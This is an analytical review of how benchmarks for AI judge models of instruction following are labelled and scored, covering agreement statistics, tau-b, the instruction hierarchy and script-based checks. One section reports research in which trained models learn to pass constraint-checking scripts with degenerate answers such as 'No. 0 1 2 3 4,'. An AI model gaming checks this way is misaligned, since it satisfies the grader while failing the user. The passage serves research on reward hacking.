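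Some of the rise in kappa from 0.67 to 0.87 also comes from a drop in the share of constraints that responses follow. Chance agreement in the later figures is (0.95 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.62, compared with 0.76 in the first round. This fits the final dataset, where responses follow 74.6% of constraints, since 0.746² + 0.254² ≈ 0.62. The first-round figures imply that responses followed about 86%. The share probably fell because instructions whose responses all pass every check produce no edges and drop out. With chance agreement of 0.62, the original 92% agreement would already have given a kappa of 0.79, so roughly half of the rise could come from this change.

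A better test is whether other people reach the same judgments without seeing them first. Wen and colleagues ran such a test to get a human baseline for their judge models. New annotators and inspectors, who had not helped build the dataset, judged the responses by the same procedure. They got F1 scores of 0.92 on "followed" and 0.74 on failures. When there are two possible answers, F1 scores are identical to the separate agreement figures that Kowalska and colleagues describe.

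These two scores give only a rough estimate of the new team's overall agreement and kappa, because the published scores are averages over instructions. The formulas above give the other missing values in the table if both sides judged the same share of constraints to be followed.

| Comparison | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, first round | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
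| Annotators and final judgments | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| New team and final judgments | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The new team agreed with the answer key about as well as two individual annotators had agreed with each other at the start. This is a little disappointing, because inspectors had worked on both the new judgments and the answer key. Some of the disagreements may be the new team's mistakes, and some may be cases where two careful teams would differ. Either way, 0.67 is a better guide than 0.87 to how closely another group would reproduce the labels.

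### How removing edges affects the graph

Annotators can't create a cycle by removing edges, because any cycle that remains must have existed before the removal. But they can break transitivity by removing A→C while keeping A→B and B→C.

Severity makes this easy to imagine. Suppose an instruction asks for a title, a formal tone and at most 500 words. All three responses are too long:

| Response | Title | Formal tone | Length |
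|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 700 words |
| B | yes | no | 640 words |
| C | no | no | 580 words |

The Pareto rule gives A→B, B→C and A→C. In each pair, the lower-ranked response comes closer to meeting the word limit. An annotator might ignore a difference of 60 words and keep A→B and B→C, but remove A→C because a difference of 120 words seems too large.

The annotator removed A→C because the comparison was too ambiguous to use, but any ranking that fits the two remaining edges, A→B and B→C, still puts A above C. A judge that ranks C first will still lose marks on at least one of those edges, so removing A→C only reduces the penalty. To leave the order of A and C open, the annotators would also have to remove A→B or B→C.

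If annotators had removed edges at random, about 29% of the surviving chains from A to B to C would lack the edge A→C. They didn't remove edges at random, so the true share could be higher or lower. A always meets at least two constraints that C misses, which should make the preference clearer. But A and C may also differ more in quality, which is a reason to remove the edge.

Wen and colleagues' procedure allows broken transitivity, but they don't report whether or how often it occurs. Researchers can count the cases by applying the Pareto rule to the released judgments and looking for missing edges.

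### Labels that began as scripts

Wen and colleagues simplify when they list the annotator of IF-RewardBench as "Human" in a table comparing benchmarks. Scripts made the first judgments for the 218 instructions from IFBench (90), Multi-IF (78) and IHEval (50).

Scripts supplied the first judgments for 39% of instructions in longer conversations, compared with 23% for single requests and 20% for instructions with a system prompt. The first-round kappa of 0.67 measures agreement between two human annotators, so it does not cover the scripts' judgments.

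People checked the scripts' judgments when they reviewed the edges, so these labels are better protected against errors than they would be with a script alone. A script also applies the same standard to all eight responses, so differences in strictness between annotators can't create an edge. But a script error that hides an edge is unlikely to be noticed, for the same reason that a human error is.

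### Cost and remaining subjectivity

Building the dataset cost about $15,000, or roughly $18 per graph and $1.64 per edge, which is not much for the amount of work. People judged the responses to at least the 624 instructions in the final dataset that had no scripts. With eight responses per instruction, two annotators per response and about five constraints per checklist, the first round alone required some 54,000 judgments. The whole budget is less than 30 cents per judgment, and it also had to cover the checklists, the inspections and the edge reviews.

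Wen and colleagues say they paid annotators fairly, at market rates, but don't publish an hourly rate. They were still applying for ethics board approval when they filled in the form that accompanies the paper. Zhipu AI, which helped pay for the annotation, also makes two of the judge models that the benchmark evaluates.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't remove all subjectivity, and suggest that having people work with language models might reduce errors in future. The experiment by Berzak and colleagues is a reason for caution. If a language model proposed the judgments and people corrected them, the answer key could become biased towards that model's judgments, and the model and others like it would then score too well as judges.

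## IF-RewardBench: scoring judge models against the graph

Wen and colleagues use the graphs to test judge models on two tasks. In constraint assessment, the judge gets the instruction, the human-corrected checklist and one response, and marks each constraint as followed or not followed. The share of constraints marked as followed is the response's score, which determines its rank. In overall assessment, the judge gets no checklist, so it has to infer what the instruction requires.

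Dedicated reward models take only the overall test, and most score each response separately. Prompted language models compare two responses and have to pick a winner, because the prompt offers no option for a tie. Wen and colleagues put the two responses in random order, so a judge that favours whichever comes first will make scattered mistakes instead of always helping the same response.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

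Comparing eight responses in pairs takes 28 comparisons, whereas constraint assessment takes only eight readings, one per response. Wen and colleagues turn the 28 results into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system. They take the procedure from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which compares all pairs for a full ranking. To find only the best response, it runs a knockout, which takes seven comparisons for eight responses.

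In the version that Liu and colleagues set out in *Voting with the Graph*, every response starts with a rating of 1500. The expected result for response i against response j depends on their current ratings R:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

After the comparison, the rating of response i changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The rating of response j changes by the same amount in the other direction. A win against an equally rated response is worth 16 points, and a win against a higher-rated one is worth more.

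*GenAI Arena* (2024), a platform that ranks generative models by people's votes, points out that the final ratings under this method depend on the order of the matches. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that each response has one win and one loss. If the comparisons run in that order, C finishes on 1500.8, B on 1500.7 and A on 1498.5. If B against C comes first and A against B last, A finishes first. *GenAI Arena* avoids this problem by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the results at once. When every pair is compared exactly once, that ranks responses by their number of wins, so these three would tie. Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't give the starting ratings or the order of the comparisons. Since all pairs are compared, the order should matter mainly for responses with equal numbers of wins.

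### Kendall's tau-b

To score a judge, Wen and colleagues compare its ranking with each graph using Kendall's tau-b and average the results:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))

Here C is the number of pairs the judge orders correctly, and D is the number it reverses. There are n pairs in total, of which t₁ are tied in the answer key and t₂ are tied by the judge. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what random ranking would give on average, and −1 means the judge reversed every pair.

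The average graph has about 11 edges. Suppose a judge gets 8 right, reverses 2 and ties 1. If only the edges count, then the answer key contains no ties and the score is (8 − 2) / √(11 × 10), or about 0.57. Pairwise accuracy is 8 out of 11, or 73%.

The score changes if undecided pairs count too. Seven responses make 21 pairs, 10 of which have no edge. Treating those 10 as ties in the answer key leaves the top of the formula unchanged, but the bottom becomes √(11 × 20) and the score falls to 0.40. A judge that ordered every edge correctly and tied nothing would score only 0.72, because ranking the undecided pairs would lower its score. Wen and colleagues describe the score as a correlation with "the golden truth preference relations", which suggests that only edges count. Neither the paper nor the guide to its released code specifies whether undecided pairs count.

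Tau-b is also lenient towards judges that tie many pairs:

| Result on 11 edges | Pairwise accuracy | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong, 1 tied | 73% | 0.57 |
| 4 right, 0 wrong, 7 tied | 36% | 0.60 |
| The same judge, guessing on its 7 ties (average result) | 68% | 0.36 |

The judge with seven ties identifies the better response half as often as the judge in the first row, but gets a higher score. If it has to guess on those seven pairs, its score drops to 0.36, even though its ability to judge the responses hasn't changed. This affects the comparison between Wen and colleagues' two tasks. Constraint assessment produces many ties because a judge that misses failures gives several responses the same score. Overall assessment requires a choice on every pair, so a judge can score lower there even if it is no worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

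### How the judges scored

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judge models, the strongest of which date from late 2025. These are some of the results, averaged over single requests, longer conversations and instructions with a system prompt:

| Judge | With checklist | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| New human team | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
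| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | 0.133 |

Even the best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked responses only slightly better than chance. A judge with no ties and a score of 0.133 gets about 57% of the edges right.

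Every language model given both tests scored higher with the checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to find the constraints in a complex instruction on their own. That is plausible, but tau-b's lenient treatment of ties could also explain part of the gap.

Even with the checklist, judges have trouble spotting failures. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score was 0.91 on constraints that responses followed and 0.68 on those they didn't, compared with 0.92 and 0.74 for the new human team. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.50 on failures. A judge that misses failures can't rank well, because every edge in the graph depends on the worse response having failed a constraint. Judges did better on constraints about numbers and formats than on those about style and role-playing, where they also fell furthest behind people. They did worse on responses from stronger models, probably because those responses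 are better and more alike, so a benchmark weighted towards weaker models may overstate how well judges perform.

Extra computation helps up to a point. GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 with the checklist when it could reason at length before answering, and 0.284 when it couldn't. Taking the majority of five runs raised the score from 0.422 to 0.484. Nine runs did no better, since voting removes random slips but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

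Few newer scores are available. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the overall test on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, which scored 0.411, well above the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Their own system, Skill-RM, gives a language model a written evaluation procedure and a library of checklists, rubrics and checking tools, and has it record evidence on each criterion before it decides. It scored 0.524, slightly above Gemini-3-Flash. This gives some support to Wen and colleagues' explanation, because making the judge list the requirements seems to recover part of the performance it loses without a checklist. All of these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what current judges can do.

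### What the human score implies about the graph

If only edges count, the new human team's score of 0.755 is close to the 0.76 a judge would get by ordering 9 of 11 edges correctly, reversing one and tying one. So the team, working carefully from the same checklists, failed to reproduce about two in every eleven edges, even though an earlier review had already removed the more doubtful ones.

Some of those errors belong to the new team and some to the answer key. A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose there are no ties, and that the answer key reverses a share p of the pairs and the new team independently reverses a share q. Their expected tau is then:

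τ = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q)

If the answer key and the new team are equally error-prone, a tau of 0.755 means that each gets about 6.6% of pairs wrong. About 600 of the answer key's 9,145 edges would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only 0.87. If the answer key has no errors, the new team is wrong on about 12% of pairs and a perfect judge would score 1. The answer key's error rate is probably between 0 and 6.6%, because it went through an extra round of review. But the two teams may also have made some of the same mistakes, which these estimates don't account for.

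A judge could therefore score above the human score of 0.755, either by being more accurate than the new team or by sharing the original annotators' habits. Small differences near the top will be hard to interpret. Gemini-3-Pro's score of 0.609 is still clearly below the human score, and unreliable labels alone can't explain the gap, since the new team was scored against the same labels.

The score also does not measure whether the checklists are right, because both groups used the same ones and any error in a checklist affected both equally. Wen and colleagues did not ask people to rank responses without a checklist, so there is no human result to compare with Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513.

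### When the system prompt and the user conflict

Wen and colleagues noticed that scores dipped on some short, simple instructions that should have been easy. They traced the dip to the 50 instructions they had taken from *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions. *IHEval* uses a fixed order of priority, with the system prompt first, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation and the output of any tools. For the formatting tasks that Wen and colleagues use, Zhang and colleagues put formatting rules in the system prompt, had the language model Claude draft user requests with incompatible rules, and then reviewed the drafts by hand.

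In one case from Wen and colleagues' appendix, the system prompt requires three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections, and at least two words in capitals. The user asks for a blog post about writing skills with five bullet points marked with dashes, two sections, and no words in capitals. The response that follows the system prompt meets all three constraints on the checklist and the one that follows the user meets none, so the first ranks higher in the answer key. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini both chose the response that follows the user. Gemini's output noted the conflict but rated that response as more useful in practice.

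On the graphs from IHEval, 14 of the 16 judges with published scores ranked responses worse than chance in the overall test. GLM-4.6 had the lowest score, −0.568. Without ties, that means it reversed about 78% of the edges, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, and Skywork-Reward-V2, the best reward model on the full benchmark, scored −0.489. Only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) scored above zero. A judge that was guessing would score near zero, so most of these judges must have consistently applied the opposite priority.

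These 50 graphs also distort a broader finding. Wen and colleagues conclude that instructions with system prompts are much harder to judge than single requests. GLM-4.6 scored 0.189 on the 247 instructions with a system prompt and 0.359 on single requests. If the published scores are plain averages over graphs, it scored about 0.38 on the other 197, slightly better than on single requests. By the same calculation, the gap nearly disappears for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.38 against 0.40) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.57 against 0.59), though GPT-5-mini keeps about half of its gap. For several of the strongest judges, then, the difficulty comes mostly from the conflicts, not from system prompts as such.

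Whether the judges are wrong about these conflicts is debatable. The argument that they are wrong is that a developer writes the system prompt to control how a product behaves, and users can't edit it. If users could cancel its rules just by asking, the rules would be of little use, especially those that protect safety or private data. Training a model with a judge that prefers the user's side would teach the model to ignore the developer.

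However, the judges were never told that the system prompt takes precedence. In the overall test, they were asked which assistant "follows the user's instructions better", which, read literally, favours the response that Wen and colleagues count as worse. In another case from the appendix, GLM-4.6 wrote that following the user's latest and more specific instruction is usually considered better. That is a reasonable convention for two people working together, and a developer who asks for three bullet points may not mind if a user wants five. Zhang and colleagues limit their own order of priority to settings where users can't change the system prompt.

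The judges may have learned their convention in training. When Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on answering conflicting instructions, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 without the hierarchy to 70.0 with conflicts, and the best open model scored 47.8. In 87% of the errors on formatting tasks, the models followed only the lower-priority instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that developers typically train models to follow a user's most recent request when it changes during a conversation.

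Wen and colleagues don't report a test in which the judges' prompt states the order of priority. Such a test would show whether the judges score negatively because they lack the rule or because they fail to apply it even when it is given. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with models that write responses, and stating the order hardly helped. Llama-3.1-70B's average score, for instance, rose from 14.0 to 17.1. But those models date from 2024, and applying a rule to two finished responses may be easier than following it while writing one.

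The 50 graphs currently show whether a judge puts the system prompt first without being told to. This is useful to anyone training a model to obey system prompts, but it is weaker evidence that a judge can't evaluate instruction following, so those graphs would be better reported separately.

### Whether the scores predict better choices

To find out whether their benchmark measures something useful, Wen and colleagues ran a best-of-8 test. They took 300 new instructions from an online chat service and removed any that resembled those in the benchmark. For each instruction, one of the benchmark's 16 models wrote eight responses. Annotators made checklists and judged every response as before. Fifteen judge models, including three reward models that took part only in the overall version, then each picked the best response to every instruction. Wen and colleagues measured the quality of a pick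 as the share of constraints it met, and averaged the quality of responses that tied for first place.

They compared the results with the benchmark scores using Somers' D. This measure takes every pair of judges and checks whether the one with the higher benchmark score also picked better responses. If no scores are tied:

D = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Fifteen judges make 105 pairs. In the overall version, the published scores put 96 pairs in the same order and 9 in the opposite order, so D is (96 − 9) / 105, or about 0.83. For three other benchmarks for judge models, the same calculation gives about 0.63 (LLMBar), 0.61 (the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2) and 0.58 (IFBench). IF-RewardBench therefore predicted the best-of-8 results better than the other three did, though 15 judges are a small sample for comparing four benchmarks.

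The differences in the outcome itself are small. In the overall version, the best judge, GPT-5-mini, picked responses that met 85.7% of the constraints, while the worst, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, picked responses that met 79.6%. Llama scored 0.000 on the benchmark's overall task, which is no better than chance, so its result here is probably close to that of random picking. The gap of about six percentage points amounts to roughly one extra constraint met in every three responses, if checklists are as long as in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues don't report how well a perfect judge would have done, so it is hard to say how much of the possible gain six points represents.

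Many judges had nearly the same score. Qwen-3-32B, Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 81.9%, 81.7%, 81.6% and 81.5%. With 300 instructions, picking one response that meets 30 percentage points more of its constraints raises a judge's average by 0.1 points, so one different pick could have swapped the order of two of these judges. Somers' D gives such a swap the same weight as a swap between the best and worst judges.

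IF-RewardBench also had an advantage over the other benchmarks because it resembles the test. Both use responses from the same 16 models, checklists from the same kind of procedure, yes/no judgments by people, and the same prompts for the judges. If the annotators' strictness or the way they split up instructions favours certain judges, it favours them in both the benchmark and the test, which raises the correlation. The result shows that the benchmark generalises to new instructions, which is valuable, but it can't show that the annotation method captures what users want. That would require an independent measure of the quality of the picks, such as votes by the people who wrote the instructions.

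On the benchmark, all 12 language models scored higher with a checklist than without one, but in the best-of-8 test, 8 of the 12 picked better responses without one. GPT-5-mini's picks met 85.7% of the constraints without a checklist and 83.8% with one, and GLM-4.6's met 83.7% and 81.7%. Ties are a likely reason. A judge that marks every constraint as followed for five responses can't choose among them, so its result is the average of all five. Tau-b penalizes those ties less than the best-of-8 test does.

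Wen and colleagues built their graphs as an alternative to winner-take-all tests, yet they validate them on a best-of-N task, which also selects a single winner, and not on training runs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) goes further by comparing its ranking of reward models with the results of both best-of-16 selection and PPO training. But a language model grades those results, so its errors carry over into the comparison.

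Chen and colleagues used Skill-RM, the judge with the highest average in their IF-RewardBench comparison, as the reward in training. The resulting model averaged 45.9 on three tests of instruction following, compared with 44.7 for a model trained on the same instructions with a different reward system, VerIF. The gain is small, and it's unclear whether better ranking caused it, because they don't give a benchmark score for VerIF's judge.

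## Labels from scripts and models, with or without human checks

Other benchmarks for judges of instruction following have fewer edges per instruction than IF-RewardBench, and most rely less on people. The instruction-following parts of RewardBench 2 and of PPE, which Frick and colleagues released with their training experiment, take their labels from scripts. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), Peng, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to build IFBench, a set of preference pairs. People wrote and labelled the pairs in LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023).

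| Benchmark | Instructions | Edges tested per instruction | What decides an edge | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (instruction following) | 160 | 3 | a script | every item |
| PPE (instruction following) | 512 | 5 | a script | none |
| IFBench preference set | 444 | 1 | GPT-4o and automated checks | none described |
| LLMBar | 419 | 1 | people | 80 pairs judged again |
| IF-RewardBench | 842 | 10.9 on average | people or scripts, then the Pareto rule | every edge, by two people |

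IF-RewardBench draws on a different IFBench, a set of instructions with checking scripts by Pyatkin and colleagues. Below, "the IFBench instruction set" refers to this one.

In the first three benchmarks, every edge runs from a response that passes all the checks to a response that fails at least one. Applying the Pareto rule to the same checks would produce these edges too, but it would also rank some pairs in which both responses fail a check. These benchmarks leave out all pairs in which both fail.

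### From checks to edges

To get RewardBench 2's sets of one passing and three failing responses, Malik and colleagues added one constraint to each request, such as answering without the letter u. They took the constraints from the IFBench instruction set and checked by hand that each suited its request, since a rule about naming variables makes sense only for code.

The five edges PPE uses for each prompt come from a much larger graph. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from a single model and used the original benchmark's checker to mark each one right or wrong. If k responses are right, the graph has k × (32 − k) edges, one between each right response and each wrong one. With 16 right and 16 wrong, that is 256 of the 496 possible pairs. They generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, then drew five pairs from each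 remaining prompt. They used no judge models or expert annotators for these labels, on the assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Even if the checker labels every program in PPE's programming problems correctly, a judge can score well on them without understanding any code. A baseline that prefers the longer response scored only 31%, so preferring the shorter one would score about 69%. Only one of the 15 judges that Frick and colleagues list scored higher than that.

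*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalysed PPE's data to measure how well the reward models choose one response out of 32. It compared them with a rule that always picks the response at the same position in the list, using whichever position turned out best. The positions are arbitrary, so this rule should do only slightly better than a random pick, yet it beat the reward model in 30 of 70 combinations of reward model and benchmark. Reward models that were more accurate on pairs also tended to choose better responses, with a median tau-b of 0.86 across the five benchmarks.

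Peng and colleagues used a model for more of the steps. GPT-4o added three to five constraints to each of 500 short requests and filtered out the contradictory instructions, which left 444. It then wrote eight responses to each instruction. An "automated verification" step chose a response that met every constraint as the winner and one that didn't as the loser. Under the procedure they describe, if only one of the eight responses met every constraint, it would beat the other seven, but the dataset would keep only one of those seven edges.

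Some of the constraints concern tone, empathy or humour, which a simple script can't check, so a model presumably judged them. This is risky because real failures are fairly rare. Suppose responses meet a constraint 90% of the time and the model is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. In 1,000 checks, it will catch 95 of the 100 real failures and wrongly report 45 of the 900 passes as failures, so nearly a third of the 140 reported failures will be false. In 264 of the 444 pairs, the losing response was marked as failing only one constraint, so one false report is enough to create the edge.

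GPT-4o's own score as a judge is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. When it compared whole responses, it agreed with the label on 85.1% of the pairs where the losing response failed at least three constraints, but on only 54.4% of the pairs where the losing response failed one. The drop could come from wrong labels, which would be more common in single-failure pairs, but it could also come from small failures being harder to spot.

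LLMBar shows how clear labels can be when people choose the pairs carefully. Two of the paper's authors, neither of whom had curated the pairs, independently judged 80 of them and agreed on 94%. With only 80 pairs, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The paper gives a human agreement rate of 63% for MT-Bench, a benchmark of general conversation.

### What a script can verify

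If an instruction asks for 10 titles of no more than 8 words each, a script can check the response by counting its lines and the space-separated words in each line. The result is exact and the same every time if the response contains only the list.

A script can miscount the titles and words in real responses. An opening line such as "Here are some ideas" gets counted as an eleventh title. The "3." before a title can count as a word, and so can a dash with a space on each side. "State-of-the-art" is one word if the script splits only at spaces and four if it also splits at hyphens. A programmer can handle each of these cases but has to think of them first, and some of the fixes depend on what the user meant by "word".

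A script like this also can't distinguish a title from any other short line. It would draw an edge from a list of ten copies of "Untitled", which passes both checks, to a list of ten excellent titles that fails because one of them has nine words. A judge that preferred the excellent titles would lose a mark.

Within these limits, scripts are much better than language models at counting. When GPT-4o mini compared responses directly, it agreed with Peng and colleagues' labels on 51.9% of the pairs with a single failure. They also built a system that has the same model write short Python programs to check countable constraints, and combines the results with a reward model and a fact check. This system agreed with the labels on 78.0% of those pairs. Without the programs, its score on the whole set fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

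Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found a similar weakness in a newer model. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 identified the right response in 71.7% of RewardBench 2 items overall but in only 34.0% of those on precise instruction following, where guessing gives 25%. Averaging eight gradings of each response raised the 34.0% to 48.8%. GPT-5.4 often gave several responses the same grade, which counted as an error and partly explains the low scores. Reasoning would probably help too, but a script can check for the letter u perfectly, so there is little reason to use a model for that.

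### Passing the check without answering

Models can also learn to pass checks while giving worse answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) tested leading models on the IFBench instruction set. Scripts checked the constraints, and three judge models graded from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. Models that met more constraints tended to answer the request less well.

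In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the request and gave a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it responded "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The script passed this response, but the judges gave it 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues then trained small models in five set-ups, using the scripts' verdicts as the reward. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Where a model had failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens (word pieces) to 152. A judge model graded quality, so the exact sizes of the quality drops are uncertain, but the shorter responses and the DeepSeek example make it hard to attribute the whole effect to the judge.

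Yoon and colleagues avoided this damage with another reward, which adds a bonus for responses that remain about as likely, given the request alone, as the original model's own answers. Quality stayed at 4.59, but satisfaction on the checks rose only to 34.6%, less than half the earlier gain.

A script can add an edge to a preference graph that is correct about the constraint but wrong about which response is better. If one response is "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and another is a good explanation with six numbers, the edge favours the first. Taking all the responses from one model, as RewardBench 2 and PPE do, reduces differences in quality but can't rule out such edges, because the same model can write both responses. Malik and colleagues read every item, which protects against this, but PPE has no such check. Its responses come from 2024 models such as Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, which may have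 had less training against scripts of this kind than current models, so repeating the method with current models would probably produce more of these edges.

### A fixed priority of criteria

Where quality matters as much as format, a model can grade responses on several criteria and a rule can combine the grades. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* does this for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered each of 100 questions six times, each time with a different set of passages. Each question and set of passages therefore gives four responses and six pairs, for a total of 3,600 comparisons. Three of the six sets lacked the passage with the answer, so the right response was to decline.

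GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, labelled each response. When the passages contain the answer, four criteria apply in a fixed order: whether the response attempts an answer, whether the passages support it, whether it is correct, and whether it is complete. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides the preference. When the passages don't contain the answer, the only criterion is whether the response declines to answer.

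Here are two responses that both attempt an answer:

| Response | Supported by the passages | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fully | yes | no |
| B | partly | yes | yes |

The Pareto rule leaves this pair undecided, because A is better supported and B is more complete. The priority order gives A→B, because support comes before completeness. In general, if aₖ and bₖ are the labels on criterion k, then:

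A→B if and only if aₖ > bₖ at the first k where aₖ ≠ bₖ.

Two responses can tie only if all their labels match. The rule also keeps every Pareto edge, because a response that dominates another is ahead on the first criterion where they differ.

Three yes/no criteria allow 8 sets of labels, which form 28 pairs. The Pareto rule orders 19 of these pairs, and a priority order decides all 28. With five criteria, the Pareto rule orders 211 of 496 pairs, or 43%, and a priority order decides them all. The direction of the extra edges depends on the chosen order. If completeness came before support, the edge between A and B would point the other way. A lawyer might well agree that an unsupported claim is worse than a missing qualification, but that is a legal judgment that we can't derive from the labels.

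Although the rule is decisive, 2,380 of the 3,600 comparisons ended in ties, mostly because the four models often behaved the same way. When the answer was missing, they usually all declined, and only 347 of 1,800 comparisons gave a preference, compared with 873 of 1,800 when it was present.

Whether the response attempted an answer decided 957 of these 1,220 preferences. Support decided 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38. The dataset therefore mainly tests whether a judge can recognize when a model should decline to answer, and it provides little evidence of how well the judge ranks two real answers.

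To check the labels, the study had three other models grade the same responses. Their labels preserved 91.7% of all the preferences and reversed 1.2%. They preserved 99.8% of the preferences that depend on whether a response attempts an answer. If this figure covers all 957 of those, then only about 164 of the other 263 preferences were preserved, or 62%. Most of the rest presumably became ties.

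The four models agreed least on support, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.77 for correctness and 0.72 for completeness. Yet support comes before both in the priority order, so one doubtful support label can override two more reliable labels. Under the Pareto rule, an error in the support label would more often leave the pair undecided.

The models graded correctness and completeness against reference answers written by experts, which probably helped them agree. But no lawyer checked the labels on the responses, and the study acknowledges that agreement among models can't replace such a check.

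### Checking a sample

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked professionals about only a sample of the data in *PRMB*, which tests how well reward models judge responses in cognitive behavioural therapy. The labels are based on how each response was produced. The preferred response is the counsellor's original reply in a published or simulated case. A language model wrote the rejected one, with instructions to include a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client. PRMB has 6,948 such pairs and a separate set of 6,945 best-of-N questions, each comparing an original reply with four faulty ones.

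Three licensed practitioners independently chose the better response in 200 randomly selected pairs, with no option for a tie. Their individual choices matched the label on 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs. All three made the same choice on 84% of the pairs, and the majority choice matched the label on 96%.

The three practitioners rejected the label 28, 16 and 12 times, or 56 times in total. The majority rejected it in 8 pairs, and the practitioners were split in 32. If the percentages are exact, all three must have rejected the label in those 8 pairs, and only one practitioner in each of the 32 split pairs. So the 8 bad labels don't look like close calls, since all three professionals independently preferred the supposedly faulty response.

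The sample gives a fair estimate of how common such errors are in the rest of the pairs. At a rate of 4%, about 280 of the 6,948 labels would be wrong, with a plausible range of 140 to 535 given the sample's size. The sample doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong, so nearly all the errors remain in the benchmark.

The sample also can't rule out that errors are concentrated in one part of the data. PRMB uses 21 kinds of fault, so the sample contains fewer than ten pairs of each kind on average. If half the labels for one kind were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by only about two percentage points.

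The result also does not apply directly to the best-of-N questions, which use different faulty responses. If each of the four faulty responses to a question had an independent 4% chance of being better than the original, about 15% of the questions would have the wrong winner.

Finally, a pair can be labelled correctly and still be a poor test of a judge. In every PRMB pair, the rejected response comes from a language model instructed to do something wrong, while the preferred one comes from an existing case. A judge might learn to tell these sources apart without being able to assess therapy. Asking practitioners which response is better wouldn't reveal this problem.

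### How closely judge models match human labels

If judge models agreed with people almost perfectly, human checks would matter less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, including leading models from early 2026. These are the highest and lowest kappas:

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|
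| MT-Bench | which answer experts preferred | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| JudgeBench | which answer is objectively correct | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| RewardBench | which response the builders chose | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Bad judging doesn't fully explain the low kappas on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge there, matched 84.9% of the labels, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 if the two possible winners were equally common, but its kappa was 0.51. This is probably because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. People also disagree with each other a lot on MT-Bench, which limits how closely any judge can match the labels, since another group of experts wouldn't reproduce all of them.

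The high kappas on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, come partly from easy pairs. One subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with those from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model (*RewardBench*, 2024). Agreement on such pairs doesn't show that a judge could label eight similar responses from one model.

JudgeBench is the most informative of the three for choosing a model to produce labels. The best judges on it are very good, but the choice of model matters a great deal, and results on other benchmarks do not reliably predict results on JudgeBench. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

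Malik and colleagues varied the amount of human checking in RewardBench 2 by task. For factual questions, GPT-4o labelled the responses, and they kept only the items where Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which response was most accurate. This removed around 30% of the items, and people only spot-checked the rest. For mathematics, people checked every item because even the best models of the time were unreliable.

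### Automatic labels or a check of every edge

The best argument for automatic labels is scale. A script can label all 16,384 responses in the instruction-following part of PPE in moments, and can do the same for next year's models. Judge models cost more than scripts but far less than people. Lail and Markham reached 85.8% on RewardBench 2 with a cheaper class of model by adding a sentence about what to look for and averaging eight gradings. This cost 1.3 times as much as a single grading by GPT-5.4.

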